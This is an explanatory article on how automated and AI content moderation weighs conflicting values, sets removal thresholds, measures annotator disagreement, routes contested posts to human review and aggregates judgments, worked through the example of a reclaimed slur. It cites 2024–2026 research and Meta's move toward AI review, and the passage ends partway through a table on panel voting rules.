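# How AI content moderation weighs conflicting values, explains its decisions and handles appeals

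## How automated moderation decides, and where value choices enter

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online platform against the platform's rules and acting on the posts that break them. Automated moderation uses software to detect posts or accounts that break a rule, and to remove them, show them to fewer people or attach a warning. Nobody can read everything that appears on a large platform, so software does most of the sorting and human reviewers see only part of the material.

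Users, reviewers and outside critics often disagree about moderation decisions. Some disagreements result from error or carelessness, as when a reviewer misses that a post is quoting someone else. Others persist even when everyone knows the facts and has read the rule correctly, because people weigh free speech, safety and other goods differently. These are value disagreements, and a post on which informed people reach opposite decisions is a contested case.

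The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, traces automated moderation back to spam filters, keyword blacklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and Al Qaida content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99% before any person saw it. Platforms began relying much more heavily on software in 2020, when the pandemic cut their human moderation workforce, and have continued to do so since.

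### One post, from rule to appeal

A gay man posts a joke about himself and his friends. The joke contains a slur for gay men that many gay people have reclaimed, meaning they use it among themselves without contempt. The platform's rules forbid slurs based on sexual orientation, and its software removes the joke.

The platform's policy staff write the rule behind that removal. The software that applies it has usually been a classifier, a model that scores posts for a category such as hate speech. Tao Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, describes how developers make one. People called annotators label example posts as breaking the rule or not. Training then adjusts the model's internal weights until its output fits the labels, and the finished model scores new posts. The platform acts when a score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.7 and the joke scores 0.78 for hate speech,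 the platform removes it.

A classifier of this kind learns from labels, not from the text of the rule. Marlena Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, blames many inconsistencies on this extra step, since the model learns the annotators' interpretation of the rule. A large language model can work from the rule itself. The platform writes the rule as instructions, called a policy prompt, and the model applies them to each post. The platform can then change the policy by editing the prompt, without new labels or retraining. Wisniak cites OpenAI's claim that this shortens a policy change from months to hours. However, Huang (2024) put the time for one post at a few seconds, which is faster than the 10 to 30 seconds a human reviewer takes but much slower than a classifier. Huang also cited a study in which accuracy fell when the prompt contained several policies. Platforms therefore tend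 to combine tools, using cheap filters for spam and language models for posts that need more interpretation.

After the removal, the man receives a notice, or statement of reasons. It may name only the post and the rule, or also explain why the post broke the rule and whether software or a person decided. He can appeal, and a person or another model then reviews the joke and either restores it or confirms the removal. Some posts reach a human reviewer without an appeal because the software could not decide.

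### The values in tension

A design guide from Northeastern University attributes many moderation controversies to tension between competing values, and the joke involves at least six.

Free expression favours leaving the joke up, because the man is speaking about his own life in his own words. Safety favours removing it, because people also use the word to threaten, and a reader who has heard it shouted in the street may want it gone from the platform altogether. Dignity supports both sides, since the slur degrades the people it names, but removing the joke treats a gay man's word for himself as hatred of gay men. Equal treatment can mean one rule for every speaker, or that no group should lose more harmless posts than another. A flat ban on the word satisfies only the first reading.

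Knowing which users are gay would help the platform tell jokes from insults more reliably, but it would threaten their privacy. The platform would have to infer or store their sexual orientation, which is dangerous information in some countries. Due process concerns whether, after the platform acts, the man learns the reason, can respond to it, and gets a reviewer who can reverse the decision.

These conflicting values can matter to the same users. The LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD, which EFF quotes, has warned that automated systems can suppress legitimate LGBTQ content and also fail to curb harassment. When Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, left some reports of hateful posts without human review, a GLAAD director called such failures a serious threat to public safety, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023). Both errors harm LGBTQ users, so a platform cannot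 protect them just by becoming stricter or more lenient.

### Four places where someone chooses

The wording of the rule is the most visible choice. "No slurs" removes the joke, while "no slurs that attack a person or group" leaves it up. "No slurs, except by members of the group" leaves it up only if the platform knows something about the speaker, so it allows more expression but reduces privacy. The Northeastern guide recommends that platforms define hate speech with representatives of the affected groups and plan for quotations and art that appear to break the rule.

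Labeling involves a second, less obvious choice. An annotator who does not know who wrote the joke may mark it as hate speech, while a gay annotator who uses the word himself may not. Annotators often disagree about such posts, but the training data usually keeps only one answer for each. Huang points out that this answer cannot be checked against an independent standard, because human classifications serve as the "ground truth" for both training and testing a model. Facebook, for example, had a panel of three reviewers decide whether the first reviewer had been right. A reported accuracy of 95% therefore means that the model agreed 95% of the time with the particular people whose judgments were used to test it.

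Language models do not remove this dependence. Huang warns that their training text over-represents dominant cultures and majority opinion. Meta also trained its moderation models partly on reviewers' past appeal decisions, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). If those reviewers tended to uphold the removal of reclaimed slurs, the models will have learned to do the same.

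The threshold turns a score into an action. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 posts contain the slur, of which 200 are attacks on gay people and 800 are jokes, quotations, news reports and friendly uses.

| Threshold | Attacks removed | Attacks missed | Harmless posts removed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95 | 105 | 5 | 89% |
| 0.7 | 135 | 65 | 15 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 165 | 35 | 35 | 93% |
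| 0.3 | 185 | 15 | 65 | 92% |

At a setting of 0.7, the system misses 65 attacks and removes 15 harmless posts. At 0.3, it misses 15 attacks and removes 65 harmless posts. Both settings are equally accurate, so the platform has to choose between them by deciding how bad each kind of error is.

The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If the scores are calibrated, a share *p* of the posts with score *p* really are attacks. If *W* is the harm of one wrongful removal and *M* the harm of one missed attack, removing a post with score *p* does an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*W*, and leaving it up does an expected harm of *pM*. Removal is less harmful when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or equivalently when *p* > *W*/(*W* + *M*). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold should be 0.5. A threshold of 0.9 makes sense only for a platform that counts a wrongful removal as nine times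 as bad as a missed attack, and a threshold of 0.3 only for one that counts a missed attack as about 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful removal. The joke, at 0.78, stays up on the first platform and is removed on the second. An engineer who picks the most accurate threshold is in effect treating the two harms as equal, perhaps without anyone having discussed it.

Meta's figures for early 2025 show this trade-off on a real platform. Bullying posts on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of viewed content, and violent and graphic material rose to about 0.09%, according to the news site TechRound. Meta attributed part of the increase to tuning its filters to make fewer false takedowns. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, ask companies to automate removals only with "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of the process. That is sound advice,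 but it doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient, which depends on *W* and *M*.

The totals also don't show who is affected by the errors. Gay users are the most likely to use the word in a friendly way, so they could have written most of the harmless posts removed in the example. Huang illustrates this with a system that is 99.99% accurate but whose few errors fall mostly on LGBTQ people or racial minorities. Documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta showed that algorithms built to find terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. EFF cites this figure alongside the company's failure to catch much hate speech, which shows that a system can be too strict with one group's speech and too lax about attacks in the same period.

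Platforms must also choose which cases go to a person. Reviewers' time is limited, and Meta told Axios in 2023 that it rationed review by criteria such as how serious a threat a post might represent and how many people were likely to see it. A joke for two hundred followers would rank low on both. Huang suggests escalating posts on which a person and a language model disagree, or posts on which the model reports low confidence. The second method misses confident errors. If the training labels treated the slur as hateful in every use, the model may give the joke a high confidence score, and no reviewer will look at it. The choice of reviewer also matters. Meta has said that it now directs some Arabic posts to moderators likely to understand the dialect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026). Sending posts with reclaimed slurs to gay reviewers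 would follow the same logic, although it would also give one group more say over the outcome.

### Easy cases and hard cases

Because accuracy cannot settle every case, Huang proposes judging easy and hard cases by different standards. Easy cases, including most spam, have a clear answer under the rules. A platform should decide them accurately, quickly and transparently, and spread its unavoidable errors fairly across groups. Hard cases involve complicated facts or conflicting values, and people may never agree on the right result. Huang would judge these by the quality of the reasons and by procedure, specifically whether the people affected received notice and could comment and appeal. He compares platforms to courts, where judges also disagree. In the twenty years to June 2024, the US Supreme Court decided 43 free speech cases, 26 of them with a dissent and seven by five votes to four.

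He lists four conditions that can make a case hard:

- the facts or the context are complex;
- the rule is vague;
- the text of the rule conflicts with its purpose or with an established moral principle;
- several rules apply and point in different directions.

The joke meets the first condition because how it should be judged depends on who is speaking to whom. It also meets the third, because a rule meant to protect gay people has silenced a gay person. For the fourth, Huang cites a ruling of the Oversight Board, the independent body of human rights experts that reviews Meta's decisions. The Board found that a Facebook decision complied with Facebook's Community Standards but overturned it because it violated the company's stated values and international human rights law.

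Huang quotes the objection that nobody can know in advance which areas are "safely bulk" and which are controversial, because what is controversial changes. He largely accepts this. He treats the line between easy and hard cases as fluid, offers his four conditions as considerations, and suggests that platforms classify more cases as hard during elections or ethnic conflict.

Whoever sorts cases into easy and hard also decides which users get reasons and a hearing. A moderator who reads the rule literally will call a joke an easy case because it contains a prohibited word, but the joke's author will disagree. These mistakes are also hard to detect afterwards, since a case classed as easy gets a quick decision and a brief notice, and nobody gathers the context that would have shown it to be hard. An appeal lets the user reopen the classification, which is one reason to offer appeals even in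 categories that look routine.

Huang also goes too far in calling accuracy irrelevant to hard cases. His own first condition concerns facts, which can have right answers. Whether the man was joking about himself or repeating an insult at a stranger is a question of fact, not values, and a justification that gets this wrong is mistaken however well it is written. The distinction is more useful for deciding where a platform should spend its effort than as a reason to stop counting errors.

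### The position in late 2026

Huang expected cost and delay to keep language models from replacing existing tools and ordinary reviewers in easy cases. That prediction is now partly out of date. In 2025 Meta reported that language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas" (quoted by the public radio station WYSU, 2025). In March 2026 it announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps and rely less on outside contractors for review (Meta, 2026). It said it would take each step only once the new system consistently outperformed current methods.

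Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that experts will continue to write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and make the most complex, high-impact decisions. These include final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts and decisions about reports to law enforcement. Users can still appeal when Meta removes a single post, but the company does not promise that a person will decide that appeal. The man with the joke lost a post but kept his account, so the explicit guarantee of a human decision does not cover him.

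Meta reported that in early tests its systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and that user reports of celebrity impersonation fell by about 80%. The systems also found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, though Meta doesn't give the underlying error rate. These results are useful evidence on fraud and solicitation, but they don't cover hate speech or harassment, where context matters most, so they provide very little evidence of how the same systems would handle a reclaimed slur. Meta also doesn't break the results down by language, although it says the systems cover the languages of 98% of people online.

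By June 2026, language models had taken over half of the review requests that used to go to people at Meta, and the company planned to raise the share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online, citing the Financial Times. Meta's internal tests found that the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. The models could still make more mistakes than people in contested areas. For example, if human reviewers made 900 mistakes on scams and 100 on slurs, and the models made 720 and 150, total mistakes would fall by 13%, from 1,000 to 870, but mistakes on slurs would rise by 50%.

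Some Meta staff think something like this is happening. Unnamed employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and often remove posts that should stay up. They also said that review teams had been cut by half or two-thirds, as Bot Mutiny recounts, and that the losses included full-time employees who handle complex cases. If so, the promise to keep such cases for people is less reliable than it was in March. The employees spoke anonymously, though, and did not trace any particular wrongful removal to an AI error. Meta rejected their suggestions of political bias. In a statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the company pointed to its test results and to users' right to appeal.

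The Oversight Board has taken a middle position. Its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, welcomed the March plan in part and urged Meta to publish the results of its testing and red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make the models fail, across cultures and conflict zones. On 1 October 2026 the Board opened a wider inquiry. The announcement, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), sets out what the Board hopes for and what worries it:

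| Potential benefits | Risks |
|---|---|
| Fewer wrongful removals | Built-in bias |
| Better explanations to users | Hallucinations, that is, invented output |
| Enforcement at a scale that classifiers and human review cannot reach | Weakness with sarcasm, humour and coded language |
| Less exposure of reviewers to disturbing material | Doubtful protection of human rights in a crisis |
| Better moderation in languages with little training data | |

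A joke built on a reclaimed slur combines humour with in-group language, so it falls under the Board's third risk. But its author would also be among the first to benefit from fewer wrongful removals and better explanations. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and will use that access in a report for the whole industry. It has asked the public how platforms should route cases to human reviewers, how outsiders could audit the models, and what users should be told about a decision and how to appeal it.

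## Measuring how contested a case is

A platform that wants to treat contested cases differently has to identify them before it decides them. The most direct way is to have several people label the same post and measure how much their labels differ. The average label doesn't show this disagreement. Suppose twenty annotators rate two posts for harm on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). Post A, a crude remark about a football team, gets twenty 3s. Post B, the joke with the reclaimed slur, gets ten 1s and ten 5s. Both average 3, but the annotators agree completely about post A and disagree as much as the scale allows about post B.

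### Measures of disagreement

Variance is the average squared distance of the labels from their mean, (1/*n*) Σ(*x* − *x̄*)². It is 0 for post A. For post B every label lies 2 points from the mean, so the variance is 4.

Entropy measures how evenly the labels spread over the options. Its formula is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of annotators who chose each label. Entropy ignores the distance between labels, so it can rank posts differently from variance:

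| Twenty labels | Mean | Variance | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3s | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Half 2s, half 4s | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Four of each label from 1 to 5 | 3 | 2 | 2.32 |
| Half 1s, half 5s | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Variance is the better guide to opposition on a graded scale. Entropy suits labels without an order, such as "spam", "harassment" and "hate speech".

Many datasets record only whether each annotator called a post toxic. For such datasets, *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) measures disagreement as 1 − 2|*a* − 0.5|, where *a* is the share of annotators who said yes. A 50–50 split scores 1 on both this measure and entropy. A 70–30 split scores 0.6 on this measure but 0.88 on entropy, so entropy makes fairly lopsided votes look almost tied.

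Krippendorff's alpha corrects agreement for chance. The correction matters when most posts are harmless, because two annotators who each marked a random 5% of posts as hateful would still agree on about 90% of them. The formula is α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ. For graded labels, *D*ₒ is the average squared difference between two labels on the same post, and *D*ₑ is the average squared difference between any two labels in the whole set. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. For posts A and B together, *D*ₒ is 4.21 and *D*ₑ is 4.10, so alpha is about −0.03, which looks like guesswork even though the annotators agreed perfectly on one of the two posts. Alpha is therefore useful for comparing whole rules or datasets, for example to learn that annotators apply the spam rule more consistently than the slur rule. Finding individual contested posts requires a measure such as variance.

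All these measures need enough labels per post. Three annotators can only split 3–0 or 2–1 on a yes-or-no question, and one mistaken label can turn a unanimous result into a 2–1 split. Villate-Castillo and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 12 to 15 annotators per post. They lowered the minimum to ten, but only about 388,000 of the roughly 2 million comments in their dataset met it.

### Splits between groups and within them

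Variance does not show who disagrees with whom. Suppose ten of the twenty annotators are gay (in-group annotators, since the joke is about gay men) and ten are not (out-group annotators). The share of variance that lies between the groups is

Σ *n*_g (*x̄*_g − *x̄*)² / Σ(*x* − *x̄*)²,

where *n*_g is the number of annotators in a group and *x̄*_g is that group's average label. If all the gay annotators rate the joke 1 and all the others rate it 5, the group averages are 1 and 5 and the share is 100%. If each group gives five 1s and five 5s, both groups average 3 and the share is 0%. The variance is 4 either way.

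When annotators split along group lines, the result depends on who is on the panel. With four gay annotators and sixteen others, the joke would average 4.2 instead of 3, even if nobody changed their rating. The platform then has to decide whose labels should count, which no measure can settle. If the split cuts across the groups, recruiting a different mix of gay and straight annotators won't resolve it. The platform should instead look for an unclear rule, missing context or a difference in values unrelated to sexual orientation, and it can start by asking annotators for their reasons.

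Groups in a small panel can differ by chance. Even if group membership has nothing to do with the labels, the expected between-group share is still (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1) for *k* groups and *n* annotators. That is 5% for two groups of ten, but 21% if the platform divides the same twenty people into five groups. Looking for the same split on many similar posts is safer than trusting one post.

### Posts that nobody has labelled

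A new post doesn't come with twenty labels, so the platform has to predict how much people would disagree about it. Treating posts with scores near the middle as contested worked poorly in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026), which tested the method on 142,658 public comments with a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The model's uncertainty had almost no correlation with human disagreement (−0.04). It gave one sarcastic comment a 96% probability of being toxic, though only 40% of the human raters had called it toxic.

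Yadav got a better signal by asking the same model six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was a threat, an insult or an attack on someone's identity, and averaging the entropy of the answers. A standard score for such a signal is the probability that it ranks a highly contested comment above a less contested one, where guessing gives 0.5. The model's own uncertainty scored 0.46 and the six questions scored 0.75, but the questions scored only 0.52 on hate-speech data from another platform. They work when they match what people disagree about. The questions were unnecessary for some specialised toxicity classifiers, whose own uncertainty already tracked disagreement fairly well.

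Training a model to predict disagreement directly has also had partial success. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, found a moderate correlation between predicted and actual variance in ratings. They also devised an "Opposition Index" to identify posts on which annotators hold opposing views. Models often underestimated disagreement on the posts with the highest index scores, which platforms most need to find.

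Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible labels, and a set with more than one label is a reason to ask a person. In the version that Villate-Castillo and colleagues describe, the platform:

1. sets aside labelled posts for calibration, say 999 of them;
2. computes 1 − *p* for each, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct label;
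3. chooses a tolerable error rate, say 10%, and finds the cutoff *q* that covers the corresponding share of the scores (here, the 900th smallest);
4. includes in the set for each new post every label with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

If *q* is 0.65, a post gets each label that has a probability of at least 35%. A post with a 60% probability of being hateful and 40% of being acceptable gets both labels and goes to a reviewer. The joke, at 78% hateful and 22% acceptable, gets only "hateful", and the platform removes it automatically.

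The method guarantees that, on average, at least 90% of the sets contain the correct label, meaning the one the majority of annotators chose, provided that new posts resemble the calibration posts. A model can predict the majority label with high confidence even when annotators would split 55–45, and the set will then contain only that label. Villate-Castillo and colleagues therefore also train their model to predict how much annotators disagree, with a margin of error for that estimate. The system sends a post to a person if the set contains both labels or if the disagreement estimate exceeds a threshold that the moderators choose.

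Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, borrow the scores from conformal prediction but do not build prediction sets. They score the mismatch between a model and each individual annotator as

(1/*K*) [(1 − *p*_y)² + Σ *p*_other²],

where *K* is the number of possible labels, *p*_y is the model's probability for the annotator's label and the sum covers all the other labels. On a five-point scale, suppose a model gives 90% to a rating of 5 and 10% to a rating of 1. Its mismatch is 0.004 with an annotator who chose 5 and 0.324 with one who chose 1. A model that gave every rating 20% would score 0.16 with both. The measure thus penalises confident disagreement with a person more than uncertainty.

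The researchers also counted "ghost predictions", which are model labels that none of a post's annotators had chosen. They tested four small open models on four datasets. The models' uncertainty generally rose with disagreement among annotators, but the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones when making ghost predictions. A platform that reviews only the posts its model is uncertain about would miss many ghost predictions.

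Lai and colleagues then examined which annotators the models resembled. With model profiles built from three of the datasets, 28–29% of women aged 30–50 from Oceania were among the quarter of annotators closest to the model, compared with 21–22% of men aged 18–30 from sub-Saharan Africa. They suspect the cause is bias in the models' training text. The gap is modest, though, and the method reduces each annotator to three numbers, which could make different models look alike. With profiles built from the fourth dataset, the closest and furthest groups differed between models.

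### Disputes among Reddit moderators

Working moderators overrule one another, so disagreement can be measured in their decisions as well as in the labels that annotators give posts for research or training. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied this on Reddit, a discussion site where volunteers do most of the moderation in separate communities. They collected five years of public logs from 24 communities, with 4.3 million approvals and removals, 56% by people and 44% by bots. They counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators had taken opposite actions on the same post or comment, and treated the last action as the final decision.

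Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of the logged actions, which the researchers describe as about one case in seven. The share of cases may be lower, because every disputed case contains at least two actions. If the 13.5% counts all of those actions, at most about 8% of the 3.7 million comments were in dispute.

A bot took part in 46% of the disputed cases. In most of these, a person corrected the bot by restoring something it had removed. Alipour and colleagues report that 87% of disputes began with a bot's decision and ended with a person's, and that in 93% of those the person's approval directly followed the bot's removal. The 46% and 87% figures are consistent if the 87% is a share of the disputes that involved a bot, not of all disputes.

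Some of the filters were crude. One removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because it matched "tren", a string on a list meant to enforce a ban on transgender topics. Another treated "europoor" as racism, though a European commenter had used it as a self-description. Disputes were also relatively common over trolling, harassment, hate speech and brigading, in which users of one community descend on another to manipulate its discussions. In these cases the decision often depends on intent. Moderators rarely disputed removals for formatting or spam.

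When one moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had on average 51 days more experience. The researchers see this as experts correcting novices. Newer moderators may also hesitate to overrule more experienced ones, in which case the final decision partly reflects who had authority.

Alipour and colleagues then gave six language models 24,000 cases, each with the community's description and rules, and asked them whether to approve or remove the comment. The table shows macro-F1, which averages a model's performance on approvals and removals. A perfect score is 1, and coin tosses would score about 0.5 if the two outcomes were equally common.

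| Model | Undisputed, people only | Undisputed, with a bot | Disputed, people only | Disputed, with a bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

The models did clearly worse when the dispute was between people. When it involved a bot, they did almost as well as on undisputed human decisions, probably because many of the bots' mistakes were obvious from the text. They also did badly on undisputed bot decisions, some of which may be mistakes that no person ever checked.

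A low score on human disputes does not necessarily mean poor judgment. At least one moderator in every such case had preferred the other outcome, so a model marked wrong may have agreed with that moderator. The comment's text also often didn't contain the reason for the decision. For example, moderators removed one cheerful comment about buying during a quiet spell at work. A classifier that the researchers had trained on the logs gave removal less than a fifth of the probability it would have given without the text. The researchers conclude that better models may not be enough. That is plausible where the missing information is outside the comment, but they gave the models no conversation or user history, and the newest dated model in the test is from August 2025.

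The communities had chosen to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial, so the dispute rate may not hold for the rest of Reddit or for other platforms. The logs also stop in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the bots were mostly simple rule-based filters. Their error rate is weak evidence of how often the language models that platforms use now make mistakes.

### Telling value disagreement from error

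A dispute over "entrenched" comes from a filtering error, and a better filter would end it. To test whether a dispute is about values, a platform can give people the facts and the correct reading of the rule and see whether they still disagree.

In 2021, Appel, Pan and Roberts showed 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans two false political headlines each, one favouring each party, and told them that fact-checkers had found both false (*Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, 2023). The probability of wanting a headline removed was 0.69 for Democrats and 0.34 for Republicans. The probability of calling its removal censorship was 0.29 for Democrats and 0.65 for Republicans.

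Respondents nevertheless rated about 20% of the headlines as accurate, so different beliefs could still have explained some of the gap. The researchers repeated the analysis using only respondents who agreed that the headline was false. Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that partisan differences remained among people with accurate beliefs about the subject.

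Party loyalty explained only a small part of the gap. Democrats were less willing to remove headlines that favoured their own side (0.64) than headlines that favoured the other (0.75), while Republicans treated both alike.

Appel and colleagues asked whether a headline should be removed, not whether it broke a particular rule. Someone who dislikes removals can still apply a strict rule correctly, so a platform should ask its annotators the two questions separately. Disagreement about whether a post breaks the rule suggests an unclear rule, missing context or a mistake. If annotators agree that the post breaks the rule but disagree about whether it should be removed, their disagreement is about the rule itself.

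Even a real difference in values may be smaller than it looks. In *Illusory interparty disagreement*, Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) described hateful posts to 3,357 Americans in December 2023, varying the group under attack, the author's party and position, and the severity of the language. Democrats and Republicans were both more likely to remove attacks on Black or Jewish people than attacks on White people, and both were stricter when the language was more severe. The main exception was speech against Palestinians, which Democrats removed more often than speech against White people, while Republicans did not. The parties differed mostly in how much they removed, with Democrats typically 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to act.

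Two groups like these share most of their priorities and would rank most posts in the same order, but they would put the threshold in different places. This would show up as between-group variance on borderline posts. A platform can check for this by subtracting each group's average strictness across all posts. If the split on the joke disappears, the groups differ in general strictness and are disagreeing about the threshold. If it remains, they disagree about this kind of post in particular.

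The participants also misjudged the other party's views. Democrats overestimated how often Republicans would remove attacks on White people and underestimated how often they would remove attacks on Black people. Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove attacks on White or Jewish people. Moderators' guesses about what will divide people are unreliable, so a platform should measure each group's views directly. The study covered only the United States and did not include attacks on LGBTQ people, so it gives no direct evidence about the joke.

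For the joke, the platform could tell annotators that the author is gay and is writing about his friends, then ask them to label it again. If annotators change their rating from 5 to 1, they rated it 5 at first because they didn't know this. Some may stay at 5 because they think the word hurts readers no matter who uses it, which means they disagree about what the rule should protect.

This is too slow for every post, and software can only approximate it. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, gave one language model five sets of instructions, each stressing a different concern, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. They then compared the five decisions and the written reasons for them. On 1,000 posts, human disagreement was highest (0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1) where the instructions produced similar reasons but different decisions. It was 0.73 where both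 the reasons and the decisions differed.

The first pattern, in which the five versions of the model identify the same things but weigh them differently, looks like a value conflict, though missing context could also produce it. One post complained that "these people" were destroying everything "we" had built. The harm-focused version favored removing it and the free-expression version favored keeping it, but the split could just as well come from the post not saying who "these people" are. Wawer and Chudziak accept that their method cannot tell the two explanations apart, and that a model's written reasons may not be what produced its decision. The method therefore only identifies posts worth examining.

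### Which cases go to a person

The usual economic argument for human review concerns costly mistakes, and it often selects different posts from the contested ones. With *M* again the harm of a missed attack and *W* the harm of a wrongful removal, let *R* be the cost of a review. Yadav takes the share of annotators who call a post toxic as its probability *p* of being toxic. As before, leaving the post up costs *pM* and removing it costs (1 − *p*)*W*. Yadav's main example sets *M* = 5, *W* = 1 and *R* = 0.5:

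| Annotators who call it toxic | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of removing it | Cost of review | Saved by review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.5 | nothing |
| 17% | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | nothing |
| 80% | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.5 | nothing |

Review saves most near 17%, where the platform is almost indifferent between leaving the post up and removing it. It saves nothing on an even split, because a platform that fears missed attacks this much would remove the post anyway. In a simulation with these costs, choosing posts for review by predicted disagreement did barely better than choosing at random. Choosing by the model's own uncertainty did better, partly because the model's calibration errors happened to put the posts with uncertain predictions near the right threshold. Yadav recommends that a platform with well-calibrated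 probabilities rank posts by the smaller of *pM* and (1 − *p*)*W*.

That calculation treats a 50–50 split over values as a 50% chance of being wrong, and it assumes that a reviewer settles the disagreement. A single reviewer would only add one more vote on the joke. The better reason to send it to people is that they can look for context, hear opposing views and give reasons. A platform that wants both benefits needs two queues, one for posts where a serious mistake is likely and one for contested posts, and has to decide how to divide its reviewers between them.

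The second queue takes a lot of reviewer time. Suppose a platform flags 100,000 posts a day and 14% of them are contested. At 30 seconds each, the upper end of the range Huang gives for human review, reading those 14,000 posts once takes about 117 hours. Three readings take 350 hours, or about 44 eight-hour shifts every day, before anyone discusses a case or looks up its context.

One way to save time is to give more attention to posts that are more disputed. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) describes such a scheme for building a test dataset, not for live moderation. Cases went to experts when four provisional judgments by AI models split 3–1 or 2–2, and were only candidates for a spot check when all four agreed. A live system would need the spot checks too, because people may disagree even when models agree. In Wawer and Chudziak's test, human disagreement averaged 0.59 on the 41 posts where the five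 versions of the model gave similar reasons and largely agreed on the decision.

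## Combining conflicting judgments into one decision

When several people judge a post, the platform needs an aggregation rule, which is a method for turning their answers into one decision. Two reasonable rules can produce opposite decisions from the same answers.

Suppose eight out-group annotators and two gay annotators judge the joke with the reclaimed slur. Six of the out-group annotators call it harmful, but neither gay annotator does. The same ten people then judge a coded insult that gay readers recognise and most others miss. Two out-group annotators and both gay annotators call it harmful. The platform removes a post if votes of "harmful" make up more than half of the weighted total.

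| Rule | The joke | The coded insult |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 60%, removed | 40%, kept |
| Equal weight to the two groups | 37.5%, kept | 62.5%, removed |
| Two-thirds of the weight to gay annotators | 25%, kept | 75%, removed |
| Gay annotators only | 0%, kept | 100%, removed |

Giving gay annotators' judgments more weight makes the platform more lenient towards the joke and stricter towards the insult. The choice of rule for combining judgments is therefore separate from the choice of threshold, because changing the threshold makes the platform stricter or more lenient towards all content.

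### Majority vote

Majority vote counts every annotator's judgment equally, requires no personal information about them and is easy to explain. It also corrects careless mistakes. If each annotator has an 80% chance of judging a clear case correctly and they err independently, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%.

The disagreement over the joke is different because the answers vary with group membership. With a thousand annotators and the same mix of people and opinions, about 60% would still vote for removal. Adding votes makes that result more stable but no fairer to the smaller group.

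In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) simulated how this affects users. They used judgments from 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each person had rated some comments for toxicity from 0 to 4 and said whether the platform should remove them. The researchers drew teams of 20 moderators with a chosen demographic mix. For each comment, one randomly chosen team member who had rated it decided whether to remove it. The researchers then used each group's own ratings to calculate how far the average toxicity of the remaining comments fell. They repeated this 2,000 times for every mix.

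Groups were generally better protected from toxicity when more of the moderators belonged to them. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in toxicity for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) users got less protection than other users until LGB people made up about 40% of the team. LGB people make up 6% of the survey that Chen and Lee used to represent the US population, so a team that mirrors the population would protect them less than other users.

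Larger panels did not solve the problem. The table shows the reduction for LGB users minus the reduction for everyone else, in percentage points, so a negative number means LGB users got less protection.

| A comment is removed if | LGB people are 10% of the pool | LGB people are 90% of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| one reviewer says so | −5.9 | +4.8 |
| three of five say so | −5.9 | +2.9 |
| four of five say so | −2.7 | +0.8 |
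| any one of five says so | −13.8 | +18.6 |
| eleven of twenty say so | −5.1 | +1.4 |

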